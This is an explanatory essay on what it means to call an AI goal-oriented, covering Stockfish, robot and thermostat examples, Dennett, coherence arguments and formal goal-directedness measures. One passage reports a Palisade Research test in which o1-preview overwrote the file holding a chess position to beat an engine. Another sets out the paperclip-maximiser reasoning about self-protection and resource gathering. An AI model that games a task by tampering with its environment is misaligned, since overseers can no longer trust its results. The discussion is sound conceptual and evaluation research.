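# What it means to call an AI goal-oriented: reliable outcomes, internal goals and the idea of a single objective

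## Two meanings of "goal-oriented"

Stockfish, a free chess program, is among the strongest chess players, human or machine, that have ever existed. According to the Stockfish FAQ, it can no longer be rated properly on the human scale, because that would require a person who could get at least a handful of draws and wins against it. Human opponents lose whatever opening or trap they try, so people say that Stockfish has the goal of winning. This may only be a short way to summarize its record and predict more wins. Or it may mean that something inside the program represents a win and steers its choice of moves.

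The same ambiguity appears in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, company heads and critics all call AI systems "goal-oriented" or "goal-directed". Several well-known arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous start from the premise that capable systems pursue goals, and how much follows from that premise depends on which meaning is intended.

### What the system brings about

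The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers expect smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction for general readers, uses a deliberately minimal definition, under which an AI's behaviour is goal-oriented if the AI "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term ...". The definition does not require human-like desires, preferences or emotions.

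MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish. Nothing an opponent does will make it go easy out of fairness or mercy, but its tactics are extremely flexible, and if an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another. It also looks ahead and makes long plans that include feints. In the behavioural sense, "goal-oriented" refers to this combination of a fixed end and flexible means. A program that only replayed memorised moves would not be goal-oriented in this sense, however brilliant the moves, because one unexpected reply would make them useless.

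Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, makes the same distinction. In the forum post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting set-ups and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about the AI's internal states. His example, adapted from a remark by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would start to seem reasonable to say it had goals, even if nobody had looked inside it. Soares treats wanting in this sense as a matter of degree. The online *Resources for Chapter 3* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also explain "wants" as behaving as though one wants.

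A statement of this kind is incomplete without the range of obstacles it covers. Stockfish reliably beats people. Against engines of similar strength, from a balanced opening, nearly every game is a draw, and the FAQ counts 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing victory. So the same program wins whatever the opponent does when it plays people, but not when it plays engines of similar strength.

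### What goes on inside it

In the other sense, a goal is a part of the system, or at least a feature of how the system works. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that control behaviour and combine with other representations, including knowledge of the world. For example, a runner whose goal is to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that regular stretching helps. The goal and the new fact together produce the stretching, so nobody has to train it as a separate habit. Abel and Ho use a standard animal experiment to contrast goals with habits. An experimenter moves the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat stops running to the old place after minimal retraining, psychologists take that as evidence that it has a goal representation, because a rat acting from habit would keep going there.

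A system can reliably produce an outcome without having an internal goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without running any procedure aimed at keeping it there. The paper uses "optimizer" for systems that search through possibilities and pick those that do well by some objective. It holds that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on its input and output. Being an optimizer requires more than containing a representation of an outcome, but in both cases one has to look inside the system to tell whether it qualifies.

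Anyone can inspect how Stockfish chooses its moves. The program explores its own possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then its replies to those, going one half-move deeper on each pass. A small neural network gives each resulting position a value, and *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) explains that the search uses these values to find the best move. Roughly, Stockfish chooses the line that leaves it best off, assuming the opponent also plays as well as possible, though it saves time by discarding more than 90% of the moves it could examine. The developers have scaled the reported value so that 1.0 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, while 0.0 means level chances and an almost certain draw. So Stockfish contains a number that tracks its chances of winning and helps determine which move it plays. In this modest sense, it is goal-oriented internally as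 well as in its behaviour.

Most AI systems are much harder to interpret, and they can fit either meaning of "goal-oriented" without fitting the other. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system may fail consistently because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with unwanted internal goals could behave well for as long as good behaviour served those goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find the same division in research on the subject, with some researchers observing behaviour and others probing the internal states of models.

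### Four claims under one word

People often associate two further ideas with the word "goal", but neither is part of the definitions above. It helps to name all four claims.

- *Reliability*: the system brings about a certain outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles.
- *Representation*: the system contains something that represents the outcome and causes its behaviour to aim at it.
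- *Unity*: one goal, or one consistent ranking of outcomes, governs the whole system in all contexts.
- *Narrowness*: that goal concerns one small thing, and the system would give up everything else for it.

A household thermostat produces its outcome reliably but has very little else that would make it goal-oriented. *The Road to Wanting*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes one that switches on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. The simplest version is a strip of two metals welded together, which bends as the temperature changes and trips a switch at either end of the range. It holds no explicit number for the temperature, predicts nothing and compares no options. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater indefinitely. If the position of the switches counts as "representing" the range from 70 to 74, then representation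 requires very little, and the word no longer distinguishes the thermostat from the runner who takes up stretching. The goal of a comfortable house was in the mind of the engineer who designed the device.

Stockfish adds representation, and within a game it also has unity, since it chooses every move by the same kind of evaluation. People begin to misunderstand each other over its narrowness. The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals*, a reply to *The Problem*, objects that a chess program does not seek out more games to win, does not bait weak opponents into mistakes, and does nothing when an opponent makes an illegal move. The post accepts that "trying to win" describes the program well among legal chess moves, but denies that it describes the program's behavior outside the board. A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied in the comments that the chess example was meant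 to show only that machines can outdo people at a cognitive task and can pursue one end through a long game. In this view, chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs, not because they lack goals.

Much of that exchange is about what "goal-oriented" means. The post's author calls a system goal-oriented when a simple goal explains its behavior across the whole world, while the MIRI employee uses the term for a system that pursues a goal within its own domain. Stockfish is narrow in that it evaluates only chess. It does not sacrifice other things for the sake of chess, because its only options are chess moves.

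A person with a career and a family has reliability and representation without narrowness. They get to work through snow and rail strikes, find another babysitter when the first one cancels, and can say what these efforts are for. Whether they have unity is less clear, but decision theory can state the question exactly. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. It can have many terms, such as one for professional success, one for time with the children and one for health. If a single utility function fitted all of the person's choices, they would have unity without being a fanatic. The numbers have no meaning beyond the preferences they record. Abel and Ho explain that in the classical theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two utility functions u and u′ express the same preferences whenever u′ = au + b with a greater than zero.

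Real people may well fail the test. Someone might rank work above family on Monday morning and family above work that night, even though nothing relevant has changed. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* expects something similar of learning systems in general, including AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which would match people at nearly all mental work). The commenter thinks such systems have something closer to a spread of possible goals, which depends strongly on the situation and changes as new situations arise.

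All four claims are true together only of the imagined paperclip maker, an AI of enormous ability whose sole final goal is to make paperclips. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* gives the usual reasoning that even a "perfectly boring final goal" could lead a system to protect itself and gather resources, since both are useful for almost any purpose. The AI would still have unity, because it would drop any of these subgoals that stopped producing paperclips. Without its enormous ability, it would have representation, unity and narrowness but not reliability. People who call an AI monomaniacal have the paperclip maker in mind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has criticised this picture, and Soares denies that early AIs will be organised around one objective.

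### Terms from machine learning

Stockfish's programmers wrote its search procedure by hand, whereas the systems at the centre of the present debate are trained neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights using examples, so that the network makes fewer mistakes. When a trained network processes an input, each unit takes on a value, and the pattern of these values is the network's internal activity. This activity changes with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. Researchers who look for a goal inside a network mainly study this activity.

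A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Arghal and colleagues write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. This notation doesn't specify how the system computes that probability. A huge table of memorised responses and a program that plans each step afresh could have exactly the same policy, and then their behaviour could not be used to tell them apart. The behavioural sense of "goal-oriented" concerns the policy, while the internal sense concerns whatever implements it.

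In reinforcement learning, the developer's set-up scores what the system does, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the standard mathematics, as Abel and Ho lay it out, a reward function assigns a number to each experience and the agent's goal is to maximise the accumulated total. Usually this is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This formula doesn't imply that the trained system has reward as its goal, because the reward belongs to the training set-up. A developer can switch it off when training ends, and the network will continue to act on the policy it has acquired. Whether anything in the network represents the reward, or the outcome the developer meant it to encourage, is a separate question.

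A language model is a neural network that has learned from text to process and produce language. Developers pre-train it on billions or trillions of examples and then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning. Some rewards come from human judgements of the model's answers, and others from automatic checks, for instance on whether a piece of mathematics is correct.

Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, and lets it act, see the result and act again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt while carrying out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. Because this definition already includes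 goals, calling such a system goal-oriented in the behavioural sense adds little.

The internal sense is harder to apply to an agent of this kind than to Stockfish. Its user often states the goal in ordinary language, and that statement may be stored in the instructions or a memory file, outside the network. The network's activity may also represent the goal while it processes those words, and its weights may carry tendencies from training that conflict with the goal. If the instruction changes, the agent will pursue a different goal with the same weights.

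## Reading a goal off behaviour

In the behavioural sense, a goal is an outcome that a system reaches from many starting points and despite many obstacles, so a tester can look for one by experiment. The tester picks an outcome the system might be aimed at, starts the system from different places, puts obstacles in its way, and counts how often it still reaches the outcome. This doesn't require looking inside the system, so the same procedure works for a rat, a missile or a language model with a web browser.

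### Two robots and a dock

Two hypothetical robot vacuum cleaners return to a charging dock in different ways. The first stores four routes, one from each corner of the room, and replays the one it needs. The second steers towards an infrared beacon on the dock and goes around anything it bumps into. The candidate outcome is that the robot is on the dock within ten minutes. A tester starts each robot ten times from each corner under three conditions, for a total of 120 runs per robot: an empty floor, a large box on the floor, and the dock against a different wall. The figures below are also hypothetical, but devices of these two kinds would produce something like them.

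| | Empty floor | Box on the floor | Dock moved | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with stored routes | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Robot that re-routes | 39 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 110 of 120 (92%) |

On an empty floor the robot with stored routes does slightly better. Starting it from different corners doesn't reveal that it relies on those routes, because its designer planned for all four, but adding the box does. From two corners the stored route misses the box and the robot arrives every time, while from the other two it pushes against the cardboard until the ten minutes are up. Its overall 50% is an average over corners where the designer's assumptions hold and corners where they don't, so it doesn't mean that the robot half has the goal. The second robot fails a few runs in every setup, but it still reaches the dock when the dock is moved to a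 different wall, where no stored route could help.

The tester also needs to know what would happen without steering. If the dock always stood at the bottom of a slope, a robot with its motor off might roll there in all 120 runs.

The candidate outcome may also be the wrong one. The beacon was on the dock in every run so far. Suppose the tester now moves it under the sofa, and the second robot drives past the dock and under the sofa in all ten runs. "Reach the beacon" then predicts its behaviour better than "reach the dock", although both fitted the first 120 runs equally well.

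### From the torpedo to the blender

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed this way of studying purpose before AI existed as a field. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The three study an object only through its output, its input and the relation between the two, and deliberately leave its internal structure to a separate, "functional" kind of analysis.

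"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. The paper acknowledges that "may be interpreted" is vague, and its examples are clearer than its definition. A clock runs in an orderly way and was made for a purpose, but its movement isn't directed at a final condition. Someone can aim a gun or fire it at random, so the goal isn't part of what the gun itself does. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in its own right. It adjusts its course according to how far off target it is at each moment, and each correction reduces that error, a process engineers call negative feedback.

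In the robot test, moving the target counts as an obstacle, and it matters when the tester moves it. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that a snake strikes at a frog too fast for the snake's nerves to correct the movement. The snake can aim again if the frog jumps before the strike, but it misses if the frog jumps during it. A torpedo can keep correcting its course all the way to the target.

Counting arrivals can also miss a goal that the system pursues badly. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient with a disorder of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When the patient tries to bring a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings further and further as the glass gets close, and the water spills. They compare the patient to a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, overcorrects and swings wider each time. The patient and the machine would both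 score zero on a count of arrivals, even though each swing is a response to the error. Recording which way a system turns after a disturbance, as well as whether it arrives, would help detect such goals.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One is to calculate from its physics. Another is to rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third is the intentional stance, in which you treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, you might expect a chess computer to leave your knight alone because taking it would eventually lose it a rook. Dennett holds that if this strategy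 reliably yields many correct predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but Dennett argues that how well it works is a matter of fact, so goals don't exist only in the eye of the observer. He imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed something real. The robot that re-routes shows the same pattern on a small scale. Nobody can say in advance which way it will go around the box, but it will probably reach the beacon.

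In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this more exact with a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes with a few errors, a description of the stripes plus a list of the errors is much shorter. As the errors multiply, the list grows until this method saves nothing. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, even if nobody has found that description. Gładziejewski (2025) still builds on this criterion in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*.

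Dennett then applies it to goals. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by one simple rule, and in principle someone could build a chess-playing computer out of them. An observer could predict its next move by working out the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or by asking which move is best for White. The second method is riskier, because the chess program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less work. Dennett also accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same data and both profit by betting on them. "Reach the dock" and "reach the beacon" are two such patterns in the same behaviour. In a house where nobody ever moves the beacon, an owner can use the first and predict just as well as with the second.

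Soares's definition of wanting "in the behaviorist sense", from *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, belongs to this tradition but is less demanding than Dennett's because it attributes no beliefs to the system. The self-filling blender meets this definition by overcoming several obstacles in a row: it contains the wrong fruit, the right fruit is in another room, and the blender has no power.

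Soares gives an example similar to the beacon problem. Early humans pursued things like good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which tended to help them leave descendants in the environment of the time. Aliens watching them might have concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but the later invention of birth control showed that they weren't. For the same reason, Soares expects that an AI that robustly pursues something may well not be pursuing what its developers trained it to pursue. He also argues that success at long tasks requires this kind of wanting, which is a separate claim about which systems will pass the test.

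### Every system maximises something

The procedure assumes that the tester has a sensible list of candidate outcomes. With no restriction on that list, every system passes.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the proof in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, noting that others had found it before. Take any system with policy π, and call everything it has observed and done so far its history, h. For simplicity, suppose that the policy always picks exactly one action, π(h). Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

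U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

If the system runs for T steps, it follows its own policy π at each one, so it collects a utility of 1 every time and T in total. No other policy can do better, because no step is worth more than 1, and a policy that departs from π even once gets at most T − 1. The system therefore maximises U. The proof doesn't require the system to be intelligent, so it applies to the robot that spends ten minutes pushing against the cardboard box and also to a brick lying on the floor.

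Any system can therefore be described as maximising some utility function U, but this doesn't help predict what the system will do, because you must already know what it does in every situation to write U down. Dennett had met the same problem when he described a lectern as believing that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The description fits, but everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, and Dennett had chosen the belief and the desire to match. U also fails the test of the 900 dots, because writing it out takes as much space as writing out the behaviour.

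One might hope for help from the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Shah explains why it doesn't help here. If an observer sees only which history came about, with no gambles involved, the conditions shrink to the demand that preferences not run in a circle, and the observer can meet that by ranking whatever happened above whatever didn't. (AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the case that the pull towards consistency matters all the same, which is part of a later dispute about where training leads.)

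So the list of candidates needs limits. Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), suggests that a goal should let us predict what the system will do in new circumstances. He compares two tic-tac-toe programs. One reads the rules and searches for the best move. The other looks up each position in a giant table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program adapts and still plays perfectly, while the table goes on making lines of three. "Trying to win" predicted what the first program would do under the new rules and got the second wrong. (Whether a table big enough to cover every rule change would have a goal is a question about what is inside the system.)

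By this standard, Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a possible goal, but not "this particular policy" or "pick actions that start with the letter A". He admits that he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory, and the obvious proposals leave gaps. Requiring the goal to concern the state of the world, and not the system's own actions, rules out U but still allows "the robot is wherever it ends up". Requiring a short description rules out any goal that copies out the behaviour, but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", which is very short. A commenter under Shah's post proposes excluding that goal by requiring that what counts as good not depend on the names people happen to use. If people renamed the actions, a program that picks those beginning with A would behave differently although nothing in the world had changed.

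In practice, I would expect most of the protection to come from something simpler, namely stating the candidate before running the test.

If someone fits a utility function to the second robot's 120 recorded runs, it will match all 120, while "reach the dock" matches only 110. But the fitted function makes no prediction if the tester then starts the robot from the middle of the room, whereas "reach the dock" makes one that is likely to be right, given its record so far.

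Shah warns that a successful prediction doesn't show why describing a system as pursuing a goal works. That description may be the most accurate account of the system, or people may know too little about it to have a better one. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Someone who knows only that it plays to win will expect it to handle whatever opponents do, but someone who also knows that it learned by playing against itself can predict that it will cope badly with tricks it never met in training, such as an opponent who stands still to turn invisible. In such a case the goal is a rough first guess, and extrapolating from it to extreme situations is unsafe.

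### Which situations belong in the test

The argument over *Chess bots do not have goals* is largely about which situations the test should cover. The post argues for including the whole world, not just legal chess positions.

The underlying argument is that many utility functions match "trying to win" on the chessboard but differ from one another elsewhere. Only a few would still look like trying to win in the outside world, and the author sees no mechanism by which training would pick those few. If anything, training should work against them, since any part of the network that dealt with the outside world would use capacity without improving its chess.

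The MIRI employee attributed the safety of chess programs to their few possible outputs, because a person could list them all in advance and confirm that none is dangerous. A general system has far too many outputs for that. The author replied that what matters is how narrow the training is, not the number of outputs. A language model trained to play chess could output almost anything, but the author would still expect it to acquire no desire to win, because nothing in its training would have rewarded one.

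Both sides are partly right. A missed opportunity counts against attributing a goal to a system only if the system could have taken it. Stockfish cannot arrange a match with a weaker opponent, so its failure to do so doesn't show that it lacks the goal of winning, any more than a torpedo's failure to follow a ship onto dry land shows that it wasn't aiming for the ship. But Stockfish's victories aren't evidence of a wider goal either. They fit "win at chess by any means" and "pick the best legal move" equally well, just as the first 120 runs fitted both the dock and the beacon. The test therefore supports attributing a goal only within a specified domain.

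A tester can observe a wider range of behaviour in a language model that controls a computer than in Stockfish, which can only choose chess moves. Willison (2025) quotes the log of a test by the research group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o1-preview faced a strong chess engine. The model reasoned that a direct approach might not be enough and set about overwriting the file that held the position. The log shows the model trying to win by means other than playing chess, but one log doesn't show that it has a general goal of winning.

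Dennett's thermostat helps explain why the domain matters so much. Dennett points out that the same control mechanism, connected to different equipment, would regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing in the mechanism itself is about temperature, so in the simple version the goal of a certain temperature belongs to the mechanism, the sensor and the boiler together. An engineer could give the thermostat eyes that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. The more such connections it has, the fewer other jobs it could do without a redesign, and the more reason there is to say that its goal is a warm room.

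### Where the system ends

That makes the verdict depend on what the tester counts as part of the system. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) explains this in terms of physics. It starts from much the same test, in which a car proves that it drives itself by arriving from arbitrary places through varying traffic, not just by completing one journey. When many starting states lead to a few final ones, an observer can't tell from the final state where the system began. But the basic laws of physics are reversible and never destroy that information, so it must have gone outside whatever the observer calls the system.

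She illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass only from right to left, so the gas ends up on the left however it started. An observer who treats only the gas as the system sees the same outcome every time and can say, accurately enough, that the gas "wants" to gather there. If the observer includes the demon in the system, different starting states still lead to different end states, because the demon's memory records where the molecules came from. The entropy of the gas falls, meaning roughly that the range of states it might be in gets smaller, but the total entropy of the gas and the demon stays the same.

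Samengo concludes that purposeful agents don't exist in themselves and are constructions of their observers. The example supports the weaker claim that observers choose where to draw the boundary but not what happens inside it. As Samengo notes, if the demon stops working on weekends, the theory that the gas wants to gather on the left starts to make false predictions.

For AI, the choice is usually between testing a language model alone and testing it together with its instructions and tools. Suppose the candidate outcome is that somebody's train ticket to Leeds is booked by tonight. The model alone receives text and returns probabilities for the next piece of text. Depending on the starting text, it will produce a poem, a tax letter or some computer code, but it won't book the ticket, so it fails the test as clearly as the clock does. The larger system also includes the instruction to book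 the ticket, a browser, and the software that feeds each result back to the model. It contains the same network, but it passes because it tries another booking site when the first one crashes and finds an earlier train when the evening one is full.

Someone could still propose a goal for the model alone, such as following whatever instructions the text contains, but it is unclear whether that counts. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* excludes systems that show goal-directed behaviour only because they look to another agent. A commenter objected that "do what this other agent likes" is surely a goal too. Shah later agreed that such systems are goal-directed, but maintained that pursuing someone else's goals is importantly different.

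The choice of boundary affects what a developer finds. A developer who tests only the model may see no persistence, then see plenty once a customer adds tools and a memory. Testing only the finished agent may lead the developer to credit the network with a goal that came from one line of instructions. Changing only that line helps to show where the goal came from. If the agent drops the Leeds booking and gets on with the new task, the instruction supplied the goal. If it keeps trying to book the ticket, something in its memory or weights is maintaining the goal, and the next step is to examine both.

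## Measuring goal-directedness from outside

A count of arrivals, like the re-routing robot's 110 out of 120, doesn't separate the robot's goal from its abilities or from the ease of the task. Several research groups have tried to replace the count with a formula. Their formulas use only behaviour, so they measure goal-directedness in the behavioural sense, and each depends on choices the tester must make.

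### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two explanations of what a system did. Either it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, or it is an "agent" that usually picks the best action for some goal. The tester supplies a list of possible rules, a list of possible goals and a record of the system's behaviour. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

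P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over the listed goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over the listed rules.

The test case was a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A rule could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell ahead of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The table shows the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

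| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

Raising e to the gap between the two numbers gives the odds in favour of an agent. For the straight path the gap is 6.85, so the odds are about 940 to 1. For the clumsy path to the blue balloon they are roughly 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that these odds are higher despite the detours because the blue balloon is hard to reach. The odds therefore measure how sure the tester can be that the triangle has a goal, and a system that pursues its goal badly can score higher than one that pursues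 it well.

The result also depends heavily on the two lists. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. When the agent list contained only fixed goals, the device explanation won with 64.5 against 92.1 (lower is better). When the researchers allowed an agent to change its goal along the way, the agent explanation's number for the same path fell to 30.3, and it won instead.

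Making the list of rules as long as possible doesn't solve this. If the list includes every computer program, some of those programs plan towards goals, so every agent is also a device with a somewhat longer description. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

They also discuss the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose workings are known. The network plays at a high level even without the search that normally accompanies it, choosing a move directly from the board position. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, whereas describing it as an agent takes only "it wants to win at Go." So there is a strong case for describing the network as an agent, even though it only reacts to the current position.

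### Better than a uniform guess

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how well a goal predicts its actions. The tester supplies the system's policy, a utility function, and an environment for trying out other policies.

A utility function alone doesn't tell us how often the system will slip up, so they consider a whole range of noisy maximisers. In situation s, a noisy maximiser makes decision d with probability

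π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of d, and the sum runs over all the available decisions d′. The number β sets how strongly the maximiser favours better options. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it stops making mistakes. Of all the policies that earn a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it builds in no assumptions about the system beyond how well it does. For a choice between n options, the score is

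MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s)] − ln(1/n),

with the average taken over what the system really does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In a hypothetical example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or right and goes to the cheese 90% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

1. The best-fitting noisy maximiser also goes to the cheese 90% of the time, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.1.
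2. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325.
3. A uniform guess gives every move a log probability of ln 0.5 = −0.693.
4. The score is −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368.

This is ln 2 minus the entropy of (0.9, 0.1), or about 0.37 nats, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that never misses scores 0.69, the maximum. One that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score falls much faster than the success rate, so a mouse that is right 90% of the time gets only a little over half the maximum. Scores also add up over decisions. Ten separate choices like this one would give 3.7 out of a possible 6.9, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

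A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note this and say the score could be given a minus sign in such cases. Without the minus sign, a high score shows only that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, and the tester has to check separately whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

If the tester has no particular utility function in mind, they can name some target variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and search for the utility function over those variables that scores highest. If the variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic system can get the top score, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Scoring a language model against the text it outputs would therefore be pointless. If the variables leave out what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.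 MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goals, which may not mean the system has none.

One of their experiments shows how the search can find the wrong goal. An agent crosses a small windy grid, with a cliff along one edge, to reach a goal in the far corner. The researchers widened the goal from one square to two, three and four, and scored the optimal policy each time. Measured against the real reward, the score fell from 37.8 for one square to between 16 and 22 for the larger goals, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. When the procedure searched for a utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one explained it better.

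An agent can also score high on this measure for something it pursues only as a means to an end. Suppose an agent books a train ticket only so that somebody can get to Leeds, and its decisions affect the journey only through the ticket. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the agent must score at least as high for the ticket as for the arrival. This helps a tester who can't wait for the journey to end, but a high score for the ticket doesn't show that the agent pursues tickets for their own sake.

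### Ability and effort

Neither formula separates a mouse that doesn't want cheese from one with a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

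For example, a model might have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If, hypothetically, random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and it could have averaged 18 cm by using all the skill it has shown elsewhere, it scores 2/3. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

The hard part is finding the 18. The researchers split each task into subtasks, tested the model on each one separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did every subtask as well as it had in isolation. For the tower, they first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block by taking as many noisy measurements as it liked, each typically off by about 10%. They then added errors of the size the model had made to the true heights of a set of blocks, picked the two that now looked tallest, and recorded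 the true height of a tower built from them. They ran 10,000 such simulations for each task and setting.

There were four main tasks, each with three to five blocks:

- *Information gathering*: build the tallest two-block tower after measuring the blocks.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: build those two towers, while 20% of actions get replaced by random ones and random passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear as distractions.
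- *Combined*: do the same without being told the heights.

In March and April 2025 the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers couldn't rule out that they reached it. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a requested pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build.

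The researchers tested whether the shortfall arose because models do worse in long conversations. When they took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length explains at most part of the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

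All eight models are old, so we can infer little about current systems from these results. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and that order largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This finding is more likely to hold for newer models, and it suggests that the score measures a fairly general tendency, at least in tasks with blocks.

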